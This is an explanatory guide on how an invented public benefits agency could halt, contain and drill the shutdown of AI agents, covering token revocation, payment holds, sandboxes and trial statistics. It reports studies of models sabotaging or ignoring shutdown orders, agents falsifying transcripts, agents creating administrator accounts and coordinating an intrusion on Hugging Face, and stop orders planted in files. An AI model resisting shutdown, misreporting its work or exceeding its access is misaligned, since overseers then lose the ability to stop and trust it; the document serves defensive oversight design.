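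Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't linked to the system that sent orders, so it couldn't stop them automatically when the firm exceeded its financial limits. The orders continued while staff looked for the fault. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

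The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in 2010. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the rule requires brokers with direct market access to maintain documented controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that firms should have controls that halt a system in response to its own abnormal behaviour. For the invented agency, this would mean linking refund monitoring directly to the stop, so that a surge of payments halts the agent before anyone has worked out the cause.

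The EU has more detailed rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) provides that an investment firm should be able to withdraw some or all of its orders when necessary, an ability it calls "kill functionality". Before using an algorithm, the firm also has to set limits on the price, value and number of its orders, and on how many markets it can reach. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, lists the same limits in its handbook.

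A firm also has to assess and validate its algorithms and controls every year, and the assessment includes a stress test that covers the kill function. Risk managers write the validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. The firm then has to correct the weaknesses it finds.

These rules are a better model for an agent's charter than an authorization to operate is, because they combine limits, a stop and regular checks of both. They also show that a stop can't undo everything. A kill function can withdraw orders that nobody has accepted yet, but it can't reverse completed trades.

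### How agents differ

Independent protection, a defined safe state and scheduled tests are all useful for AI agents. Failure probabilities are much harder to transfer because they depend on a fairly stable fault rate. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices work in the same conditions for ten years and have 14 dangerous failures, or about one per 536 device-years. An engineer could use that rate to plan future tests.

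No agency has 750 identical agents doing the same job for ten years. The developer may replace the model after a few months, and a new tool may let the agent act in ways the stop doesn't cover. A valve usually deteriorates gradually, but a software update can break a stop instantly. If that happened the day after an annual test, the fault could remain for almost a year. Agencies therefore also need to test after each significant change, and they can't assume successful tests of an old version apply to a new one.

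The second difference is that machines such as trains don't try to avoid being stopped. Perez writes that a train resists only through its momentum, but a capable agent may recognise a stop mechanism and act to defeat it. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

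These experiments used artificial situations and models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a benefits agent would resist. In a separate benchmark of more realistic situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. Even a low rate would make drills less reliable, because models, unlike valves, often suspect that they are being tested. An agent that stops when asked in a drill might not do so in other circumstances. Testing whether the agency can cancel the agent's credentials gives stronger evidence, because that stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

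Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. But an agent's stop has to check who is giving the order, and do it quickly enough not to delay a real emergency stop.

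## Where can a running agent be stopped?

An agent's parts usually run on several computers, often owned by different organisations, so stopping one part can leave the others running. If a duty manager at the invented benefits agency presses a stop button, what stops depends on which part the button controls.

### Six places to act

Perez identifies six places where someone can stop an agent. The last column of this table applies them to the invented agency, which runs its harness in a rented cloud account and uses a model that the developer hosts.

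| Site | Who usually controls it | What halts | What may continue | Can the invented agency act alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Developer | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | No, it needs the developer |
| Interfaces to tools | Deployer | Use of that tool | Retries, or the same task by another route | Yes |
| The harness's server | Deployer or cloud company | The harness on that server | A copy of the harness on another server | Yes, through its cloud account |
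| The model's servers | Developer | Answers to the harness | The harness, with tool calls already issued | No, it needs the developer |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computing, if the chips had a built-in control | Chips that their owners already have | No |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | Only for machines in its own building |

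Suppose the agent starts sending wrong refunds while 12 refund requests are waiting in the harness. If the developer blocks the model, no new requests appear, but the harness can still pay those 12. If the agency closes the refund tool, the harness may keep retrying the requests and succeed once somebody reopens it. If the agency shuts down the harness's server, a cloud service that automatically restarts failed programs may bring the harness back within minutes.

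The agency would therefore do best to start by cancelling the agent's token at the payment system's interface. The agency controls that interface itself, and the payment system will then refuse the agent's refund requests whichever part of the agent is at fault. But the agent could still change addresses, so staff also need to cancel its access to the records system. They can then turn off automatic restarts, shut down the harness, and ask the developer to block the account.

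The last two sites are much less useful to a public body. Export controls can restrict who buys advanced processors, but not what the buyers do with them. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and in a shared data centre it would stop other people's services.

Perez says the list isn't complete. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to intervene. The invented agency would have a similar channel if its sub-agents could all write to the same folder.

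### What the agency needs from its supplier

The agency can stop sending requests to the model and ignore any further output, though it can't stop the model itself. This is enough for most faults. The agency needs the developer's help when the fault lies in something the developer runs, such as a web-search tool, or when somebody has stolen the agency's key to the model and is using it from elsewhere.

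An agency may find it hard to learn in advance what help a developer would give in stopping an agent. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which most developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features. The agency could ask for a contract that names a contact available at all hours and sets deadlines for the developer to block the account and confirm that it has done so.

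A supplier can also stop the agent when the agency wants it to keep running. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users because it couldn't separate users by nationality, as a US government order required. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. A department that depended on either model would have needed its fallback for more than two weeks, although its agent hadn't caused the shutdown.

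### What Britain's cyber-security agency advises

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. The NCSC wants organisations to work out how much autonomy an agent needs, and what could go wrong, before they deploy it.

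Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC also advises organisations always to run agents in a "robust sandbox", a closed environment that controls what the agent can communicate with on the same computer and over a network. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. For the invented agency, closing the sandbox's connections would cut off every outside tool at once, which is quicker and safer than closing each tool separately.

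The NCSC also tells organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to see where an agent's activity comes from. This can make it much faster to stop the agent. Hugging Face halted the intrusion in July without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. If the invented agent started flooding a bank with requests, the bank could block them itself, but it would need to know whom to call to stop the agent.

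Three months earlier the NCSC had co-written broader guidance with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider alternatives for repetitive tasks that may carry less risk than an agent. In the invented refunds example, the agency already has a list of claimants and amounts, so an ordinary payment program could send the money. The refunds would then involve no model to stop, and the agency could use the agent only for the address corrections, which involve reading letters.

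Some suppliers now sell tools for isolating agents. Blycha and colleagues describe Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026. The platform confines each agent to a sandbox enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine runs on separate hardware, so an agent that took over its own server shouldn't be able to switch it off.

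These are a supplier's claims, and Blycha and colleagues cite only Nvidia's press release for them. Even if the platform works as described, stopping an agent when it tries to leave the sandbox would do little to catch the benefits agency's most likely faults. An agent can pay the wrong claimant through its permitted refund tool without trying to leave the sandbox.

### The minutes after the order

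The payment system in the invented agency checks whether anyone has revoked a token before it accepts a refund. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, which is faster and doesn't depend on another system. If the payment system worked that way, the agent could keep paying refunds after the head of payments ordered it to stop.

Suppose the agent is issuing two refunds of 200 a minute when she gives the order, and the agency immediately stops issuing new tokens. In the worst case the agent received its current 15-minute token a moment earlier. It can then make another 30 refunds, worth

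2 × 200 × 15 = 6,000.

If the order comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is half that, or 3,000. These figures assume that the agent hasn't already used much of its 24-hour limit of 10,000. That limit also matters if somebody forgets to tell the service that issues tokens, because the agent would otherwise keep getting new ones indefinitely.

The agency could reduce the loss in several ways:

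| Design | Most the agent can pay out after the order | Cost in reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15-minute tokens, no revocation check | 6,000 | A long outage of the token service stops refunds |
| 5-minute tokens, no check | 2,000 | Shorter outages also stop refunds |
| 1-minute tokens, no check | 400 | Almost any outage stops refunds |
| 15-minute tokens, live check before each refund | Only a payment already in progress | Refunds also stop when the revocation service is down |
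| 15-minute tokens, no check, 30-minute hold on payments | Nothing, if staff freeze the held payments in time | Every refund arrives half an hour later, and the queue can fail |

Shorter-lived tokens make the agent depend more on the service that issues them. If the agent replaces each token when it expires, an outage interrupts its work only if a token expires during the outage. A three-minute outage has a one-in-five chance of interrupting work with 15-minute tokens and a three-in-five chance with 5-minute tokens, and it is certain to do so with 1-minute tokens. Over the charter's 90 days, the agent would also need 129,600 1-minute tokens, compared with 8,640 15-minute tokens.

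A live check removes nearly all of the delay, but the payment system has to reach the revocation service for every refund. If that service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the agent can't issue refunds during that time. The agency could let refunds through whenever the check is unavailable, but an attacker could then restore the 15-minute window by taking the service down. Some systems reduce the load by reusing each answer for, say, a minute, which would let through up to 400 refunds after a revocation.

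A payment hold can also catch refunds issued before the order. Suppose the fault began ten minutes before anyone noticed. The agent has issued 4,000 refunds by the time of the order and can issue another 6,000 before its token expires, which would bring it to its daily limit. With a 30-minute hold, the first of these payments leaves for the bank 20 minutes after the order. Freezing the queue before then stops all 10,000 refunds, which would still go out if staff only cancelled the token.

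Holding a refund for another half-hour hardly matters when it is already months late. A hold would matter much more for an emergency payment to someone with no money for food, so an agency might want to check those payments live instead of holding them.

The invented agency could also limit how often the agent issues refunds. At an average of 90 each, 10,000 a day is only about 111 refunds, so the agent doesn't have to issue two a minute. A limit of one every five minutes would still allow 288 a day. Even with 15-minute tokens and no revocation check, the agent could then send at most three refunds after the order, worth 600. The limit would barely reduce reliability, and the first draft of the charter should have included it.

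For this agency, the best combination is probably live checks, 15-minute tokens and the slower rate. If the revocation check has a hidden fault, the token still expires within 15 minutes.

### Four kinds of halt

Staff also have to decide how abruptly to stop the agent. They can halt it immediately or wind it down in a controlled way, like the two kinds of emergency stop for machines. They can also narrow what the agent may do, or let its authority expire unless somebody renews it.

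To halt the agent immediately, the agency cancels every token at once. This is the right choice if staff suspect an attack or can see money going to the wrong people. It can leave a payment's status uncertain, because the bank may have paid Ms Hale before the harness could record the result. An officer who then pays her by hand without checking with the bank could pay her twice.

In a controlled wind-down, the harness takes no new cases, finishes the current payment, completes its records and gives up its tokens. This leaves cleaner records, but it relies on the harness working properly and gives an agent under an attacker's influence more time to act. A deadline limits this risk. The invented agency could give the harness one minute and then cancel the tokens whether or not it had finished. Even if the harness ignored the order, it could pay out no more than 400 in that time, at two refunds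 a minute.

Narrowing permissions is useful when staff know which action has gone wrong. They could stop the agent from issuing refunds but let it keep correcting addresses. Software could do this automatically after an early warning. Perez cites an experiment in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations by agents that were gradually drifting beyond their task, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. One experiment doesn't show that such a monitor would work in a benefits office, but acting on a false alarm would do little harm if refunds only had to wait for an officer.

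Staff may misjudge the fault. If a fraudster is behind the wrong refunds, an agent that can still change addresses may redirect cheques that officers send by hand. It is safer to halt the agent completely until somebody knows the cause, and then restore the permissions that seem safe.

If an agent's authority expires unless someone renews it, the agent stops by default instead of continuing to run. Researchers have proposed AI processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their permission to operate. Perez notes that this approach depends on who decides whether to renew, and on what evidence.

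The invented agency's tokens expire too, but software replaces them automatically, so they give no protection if the staff aren't paying attention. The agency could have the duty manager check the previous day's refunds each morning and confirm that the agent should continue. Without that confirmation, the token service would issue no more tokens. The daily limit would then cap the loss from an unnoticed fault at 10,000 before the next review. But refunds would stop whenever the duty manager was ill and had no deputy, and most of the benefit would be lost if the manager got into the habit of confirming without looking.

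### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent at any of the six sites does not reverse what it has already done outside its own system, such as sending letters, making payments or changing records. Perez calls these effects the blind spot of stopping. Unfinished work that the agent started may also continue by itself.

Staff should deal with the unfinished work first, because they can still prevent some of the harm. At the invented agency, this work could include requests waiting in the harness, a job scheduled for midnight, letters in the mail system and payments in the hold. Staff need a separate way to freeze each of these. Deleting the items would be a mistake, because most of the refunds are probably correct and the rest are evidence. Once the agent has stopped, an officer can release, cancel or correct each item.

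The monitor's reservation guards against double payments while the agent is running. A harness that restarts the next day might still resend a request that got no reply before the halt, so the payment system should also give each refund a unique reference and refuse to pay the same reference twice.

Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. If staff cancel the sub-agents first, the main agent may start new ones. The agency should therefore block the creation of sub-agents, then cancel the main agent's token and every token derived from it. Staff can then compare the list of registered IDs with the programs still running, because a sub-agent with a separately issued password might keep working after all the tokens are cancelled. The sub-agents in the invented example can only read documents, but any still running would be opening claimants' files after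 the agency had withdrawn their authority to do so.

Once an action is complete, staff have to offset it as far as possible with a new one, which software engineers call a compensating action. The agent's log has to contain enough information to make this possible. Suppose the agent wrongly changed 40 addresses between nine and ten o'clock. It is better to restore those 40 records individually than to return the whole database to its nine o'clock state, which would also erase every correct change staff made in that hour. The log must contain each old address, and staff must check that nobody has updated the record since the agent changed it.

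Restoring an address doesn't bring back a letter already sent to the wrong house. If the letter contained a cheque, staff should cancel the cheque before correcting the record, because somebody could cash it in the meantime. If the letter contained personal information, the agency may also have to tell the claimant about a data breach.

Payments are harder to reverse. The agency can ask a claimant to return a mistaken refund of 200, but she may have spent it. Deducting it from her next award would be a new decision about her benefit, requiring its own legal basis and an officer to make it. A correction can therefore cause more hardship than the original mistake, and for small amounts the agency might reasonably accept the loss. Written promises can be even harder to reverse. Joseph Pintarich, for example, took out a bank loan relying on a letter that the Australian tax office later disowned.

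Perez makes a similar point about an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Unwinding those trades would be slow, expensive and incomplete. He also cites a survey of agent security that found many deployed agents lack rollback or similar safeguards. Before signing a charter, an agency should therefore work out how it would compensate for each action the charter permits. If it has no good way to compensate for an action, it has a strong reason to require an officer's approval or a hold.

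### Why the stop shouldn't depend on the agent

Theoretical work on shutdown gives several reasons not to rely on telling the agent to stop and letting it close its own queues, though this would be simpler.

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, shows when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person who may switch it off. Let *u* be the value of the action to that person, which the machine doesn't know. If the person knows *u* and allows the action only when it is positive, the expected value of each choice is:

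- act at once: E[*u*]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(*u*, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. For example, suppose a batch of refunds has a 60% chance of being right, worth +10, and a 40% chance of being wrong, worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person blocks the batch if it is wrong.

The value of waiting depends on how uncertain the machine is about the batch and how often it expects the person to be wrong. If it is certain that the batch is right, waiting gains nothing. If it expects the person to be wrong 40% of the time, the value of waiting falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If it expects even more mistakes, it does better by bypassing the switch. An agent that overestimates its own accuracy, or underestimates the duty manager's, could therefore resist a stop even if it shares the agency's aims.

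Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong found that repeatedly interrupting a machine that learns by trial and error from rewards can affect what it learns. Suppose a program earns a reward for each completed case, and staff often interrupt it when it handles cheques. It may learn to avoid cheques, or to avoid being interrupted. In other circumstances it may learn to seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that designers can make some learning methods, though not all, "safely interruptible", so that interruptions don't distort what the machine learns.

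The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents that choose in ways that seem reasonable will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Useful qualities such as patience can strengthen this incentive. A patient agent gives weight to results far in the future, so it may accept a loss now to keep working later.

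A large penalty for disobedience doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. An agent that loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop will still ignore it for a task worth 1,001. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that no ordinary scale of value can make disobedience always unacceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. They propose ranking obedience to a stop above every other goal, however much those goals are worth.

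None of this proves that a present-day language model will resist shutdown, because the theorems apply to idealised agents and it is unclear how closely a benefits agent resembles one. But experiments give another reason not to rely on an instruction to allow shutdown. In the tests by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, most models became more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt. The system prompt holds standing instructions that rank above a user's message, so a developer might have expected the models to resist less.

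The agency can put the stop mechanism outside the agent's control, so it doesn't need to determine what the agent would do. Perez recommends that the mechanism that checks and carries out a stop order be independent of the agent. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid order applies to it or to disable the mechanism. In the invented agency, this means the agent's account can't issue or renew its own tokens, restart the harness, change the job schedule or release held payments. Staff can check each of these permissions without knowing anything about the model.

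Asking the agent to cooperate, for example by listing its unfinished cases, can still help. But even perfect obedience isn't enough, because the systems around the agent must also be able to cope when it stops, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. If the invented agent stopped as soon as someone asked, the payments in the hold would still go to the bank unless staff had a way to freeze them.

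## How is an agent's shutdown tested?

A stand-down drill orders working agents to stop and checks that their access and activity have ended. Like the proof test of a shutdown valve, it is meant to find hidden faults. Homeland Security Newswire argues that an organisation should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey such an order. Taken literally, this rules out a realistic test, because an agent with no access has none to remove. But an agency can run the first drills in a copy of its systems, with made-up claimants and a separate bank account, and then repeat them on the live system with a very low limit on refunds.

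### What counts as a pass

The agency should define a pass before the drill, because staff may later excuse a sub-agent that kept running for only a few minutes. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece about telecoms networks, Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence that an agent has stopped. He would independently check queued actions, credentials, delegated tasks and logs. A public body also has to check that people still get their service.

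| Condition for a pass | Evidence at the invented agency | How a false pass can arise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access has ended | The payment and records systems refuse a test request that uses the cancelled token | The token service lists the token as cancelled, but the payment system never checks |
| Processes have ended | The servers' lists of running programs include no agent or sub-agent | A scheduled job restarts the agent at midnight |
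| Queued actions are on hold | No payment, letter or scheduled job goes ahead | The agent has stopped, but the post room sends its letters at five |
| Records are complete | The log matches the payment ledger and still records new events | The log is quiet because logging stopped too |
| The service is on its fallback | An officer pays a test claimant by hand | Officers are on duty but can't open the list of claimants |

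The agency also has to watch for long enough. Because its agent issues at most one refund every five minutes, an agent that ignored the order might still do nothing for almost five minutes. Observers should wait at least until the 15-minute tokens have expired and the next scheduled job is due.

A drill differs from retiring an agent for good because the agency will need the agent's memory to restart it and its logs to judge the result. The Australian Government's *Decommission* tells agencies to shut down a retired agent's processes, deal with its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs.

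### The drill, step by step

1. **Start real work.** The agent processes test cases until it has a refund in progress, payments in the hold, a letter in the mail queue and sub-agents reading documents.
2. **Record the starting position.** Observers list the running programs, valid tokens and queued items, and check that the clocks on the different systems agree. If the payment system's clock is a minute slow, a refund issued after the order will appear to come before it.
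3. **Give the order in mid-task.** The duty manager uses the button or telephone number that staff would use in an emergency. If an engineer types a command instead, the drill misses any fault between the duty manager and the engineer.
4. **Watch each part stop.** Observers note when each system accepts its last action from the agent or a sub-agent.
5. **Try the cancelled access.** A tester sends a harmless request with the old token. The system should refuse the request and log it, which also shows that the log still works.
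6. **Run the fallback.** Officers handle several cases by hand.
7. **Restart.** A stop-holder approves the restart, and staff check that the agent doesn't repeat finished work or regain permissions it should have lost.

The drill produces two main measurements:

time to stop = time of the last accepted action − time of the order

actions after the order = number of actions accepted in that interval

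Both have to come from logs that the agent can't alter. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A payment system's own ledger is better evidence than an agent's account of what it did.

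### The invented agency's first drill

The invented agency decides that refunds must stop within one minute of the shutdown order and everything else within five. It holds its first drill on a Tuesday morning.

| Time | Event | Source of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:00:00 | The duty manager presses the stop button | Observer's clock |
| 11:00:20 | The records system accepts an address correction | Records system |
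| 11:00:35 | The token service cancels the agent's token | Token service |
| 11:00:50 | The payment system refuses a refund | Payment system |
| 11:01:30 | The harness shuts down, staff freeze the queues and the dashboard turns green | Server and observer |
| 11:08:10 | A sub-agent opens its last test file | Records system |
| 12:00:00 | A scheduled job starts the harness, which can't get a token | Server and token service |

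No refund went out after the shutdown order, so the drill would have passed if the agency had checked only payments. But stopping took 8 minutes and 10 seconds. After the order, the systems accepted one address correction, and the sub-agent, which had its own unlisted password, opened five files. The agency therefore marks the drill as failed, replaces the password with a token that depends on the main agent's token, disables the noon job and repeats the drill.

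The fallback also has a fault. The officers can make payments, but the list of claimants is in a folder that only the agent's account can open. A colleague takes 40 minutes to find a copy.

The restart goes better. The bank had received one refund just before the order, but the harness never recorded a reply. When the harness resends the request, the payment system recognises the refund's reference and rejects the duplicate. Staff then release the held payments one at a time and keep the agent on a low limit for an hour.

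A restart test should also check that the original problem doesn't return. On 5 July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI responded to an earlier intrusion by its test agents. It took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added further protections, then resumed cyber-security tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages through the same service.

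### Will the model obey?

A shutdown drill should succeed even if the model ignores the order to stop. The model's response still matters, because an agent that cooperates leaves cleaner records, and one that keeps trying to operate may find a gap in the other controls.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how seven models respond to an order to stop. They used recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each recording off partway through, inserted the order and logged what the model produced next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check the order's digital signature. They tested each model with six wordings of the order at ten positions in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials.

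On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B varied much more between the two sets, failing in 0.9% of trials on the first and 11.7% on the second. The sets used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap. An agency still can't assume that a model that stops reliably in one harness will do so in another.

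In most of the failures on the two sets of programming tasks, the agent ran commands to continue the work rather than refusing to stop or asking for more time. An agency that only read the agent's replies would miss these failures. Some models treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop and told that the budget was nearly spent, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

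The signature check seems to help. In earlier trials without it, Qwen failed 47.5% of the time on the second set and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed 23.0% of the time, compared with zero when the check was available. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better without it. Models also sometimes disobeyed orders they had confirmed. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the harness had reported to the model that the signature was valid.

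The timing of the shutdown order also affected the failure rate, but in opposite directions on the two sets of tasks. On the first set, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, where models more often wrote that the work was nearly finished. On the second, Qwen's failures fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated fewer of the later orders as suspicious. The invented agency should therefore give the order at different stages of a refund, including just before the agent completes it.

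These trials can't replace a shutdown drill. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models proposed, and no program shut down when a model wrote that it was stopping. They tested only programming work, and they didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent people from giving a shutdown order.

In other laboratory experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown or another agent's. Financial Express reports that in one study this became more common as more agents took part. The settings were artificial, and in the benchmark of benign scenarios that Perez cites, the rate of resisting shutdown was 15.8%, among the lowest rates for the motives it covered.

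*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that agents in realistic tasks rarely broke rules to reach their goals. Making a forbidden shortcut more useful had more effect than raising the stakes of the task. A drill should therefore include cases that the agent can finish only by using the access it has just lost.

### Why test several agents together?

According to METR, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched shared a message board in the July 2026 incident, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face. A check of ten random agents could easily have missed all 1,200, and testing one agent alone couldn't have revealed any cooperation.

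The agents achieved things together that none could have alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Stopping the coordinator would not by itself have cancelled the work it had already assigned.

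Easy test cases might also have hidden the problem. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The invented agency should therefore give its agents some cases they can't complete, such as a refund for a claimant whose file is missing.

Stopping the agents took several attempts. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 20 July, after the attack, OpenAI halted the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the main family of models was off. On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version from that family, which had little traffic. A drill should therefore look for unregistered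 programs and accounts as well as checking off the registered ones.

METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI, lacked a small part of the agents' communications and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agents also ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident shows less about ordinary agents. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, its production harness and standing instructions could reduce such intrusions more than a hundredfold.

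There is also a theoretical reason to test agents together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows that agents that accept human correction individually can fail to accept it as a group when they consider one another's choices.

Suppose the invented agency adds a second agent that answers claimants' letters. If staff stop the refund agent, the letters agent may see the unpaid cases and promise claimants their money by Friday. The agency needs one drill that stops only the refund agent, to check that the letters agent neither takes over its work nor makes promises about it. Another should stop both agents while they are exchanging information.

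### Making the drill harder

Once the agency passes the basic drill, it can disable one way of stopping the agent. If the stop button doesn't work, the duty manager should know to telephone the head of IT security, who can cancel the tokens directly. If the revocation service is down, the payment system should refuse every refund because it can't check the token. The agency should test these faults separately before combining them, or it won't know which one caused a failure.

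In an announced drill, the duty manager is already waiting beside the button, so an unannounced drill is needed to test whether staff notice a problem and decide to act. For example, the organiser could make the agent send the same refund repeatedly to a test claimant, and time the response from the first wrong payment. The organiser needs a code word to end the drill in case a real emergency begins. After the July attack, OpenAI set a deadline for this kind of decision. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity.

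The agency should also keep its plans for the drill out of any mailbox, calendar or folder the agent can read. A model may still guess it is in a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score was 0.95 or more for the two sets of programming tasks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. Test cases based on ordinary, anonymised claims would probably be less conspicuous than obviously invented ones.

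Another drill uses an order from someone without authority. A tester might telephone the duty manager and claim to be the new head of payments, or hide an instruction to stop in a claimant's letter. The agent should keep working, and a stop-holder should hear about the attempt. Biyani and colleagues planted such orders in files and query results and gave the models no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did. The models that best obeyed genuine orders tended to be the easiest to stop with a planted one, so an agency that tests only genuine orders may choose a model that any claimant can switch off.

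### How many successful trials are enough?

If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure rate is below *p* at 95% confidence, the agency needs enough passes to make that chance no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5%, *n* is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. For a rate of 1%, the same formula gives 299. A stop that failed 5% of the time or more would pass all 59 trials less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a stop which passes them all has a 95% probability of being good.

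These numbers assume no failures. If the agency decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs 93 trials to support a failure rate below 5%. An agency that repairs the stop after a failure should restart its count from zero, because the earlier trials tested the unrepaired version.

If the agency ran one full drill every ten weeks, 59 drills would take more than 11 years. But it can automate the technical part. If starting a test agent, cancelling its token and checking the result takes five minutes, 299 trials take about 25 hours. Those trials would provide good evidence about cancelling tokens but wouldn't test whether the duty manager answers the telephone.

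The trials also have to be independent, and repetitions of one scenario are not. Suppose the stop always fails when a scheduled job is about to start, and the job runs every night at midnight. The agency could run 59 trials at eleven in the morning, pass them all, and never detect the failure.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If an agency runs *n* trials in groups of *m* repeats, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, the trials are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

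*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 60 successful trials, made up of ten repeats of each of six scenarios.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

When every trial passes, the agency can't estimate ρ from the results, so it can't know which row applies. It would do better to run 60 different scenarios once each, varying the time of day, the unfinished work, the wording of the order and the person who gives it. Biyani and colleagues allow for the same problem in their error estimates. They had 3,000 responses from each model on each set, but treated the 50 tasks as the independent units and kept all 60 responses to a task together.

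A model update weakens the result further. The formula holds only if *p* stays the same, but the new model may respond differently to an order, start more sub-agents or leave more work in the queues. The old trials still count for steps that work without the model, such as the payment system refusing a cancelled token, as long as nobody has changed them. The agency needs new trials for everything else.

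### Which changes require a retest?

| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New model version or standing instructions | Full drills at several stages of a task |
| New harness or server | A full drill, including the restart |
| New tool, data source or queue | A stop while the agent is using it |
| New sub-agent or second agent | A drill with all the agents working |
| Change to the token service, payment system or log | Repeated automated trials, then one full drill |
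| New stop-holder, rota or telephone number | An order through the ordinary human channel |
| New fallback staff or procedure | An hour of work by hand |
| A failed drill or a real emergency stop | The same scenario after the repair, then a variation |

OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks can together open a security gap, and it plans to test its controls continually. The invented agency could run a few automated trials every night and reserve full drills for significant changes and each charter renewal. If a nightly trial fails, the agent shouldn't start work in the morning.

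### Published results

It is unclear whether any public body has published the results of a stand-down drill on its own agents, though a targeted search might find some. Related publications by public bodies deal with other questions. For example, Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) discusses a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that describes an incident rather than a drill, in which agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during the institute's own cyber-security tests.

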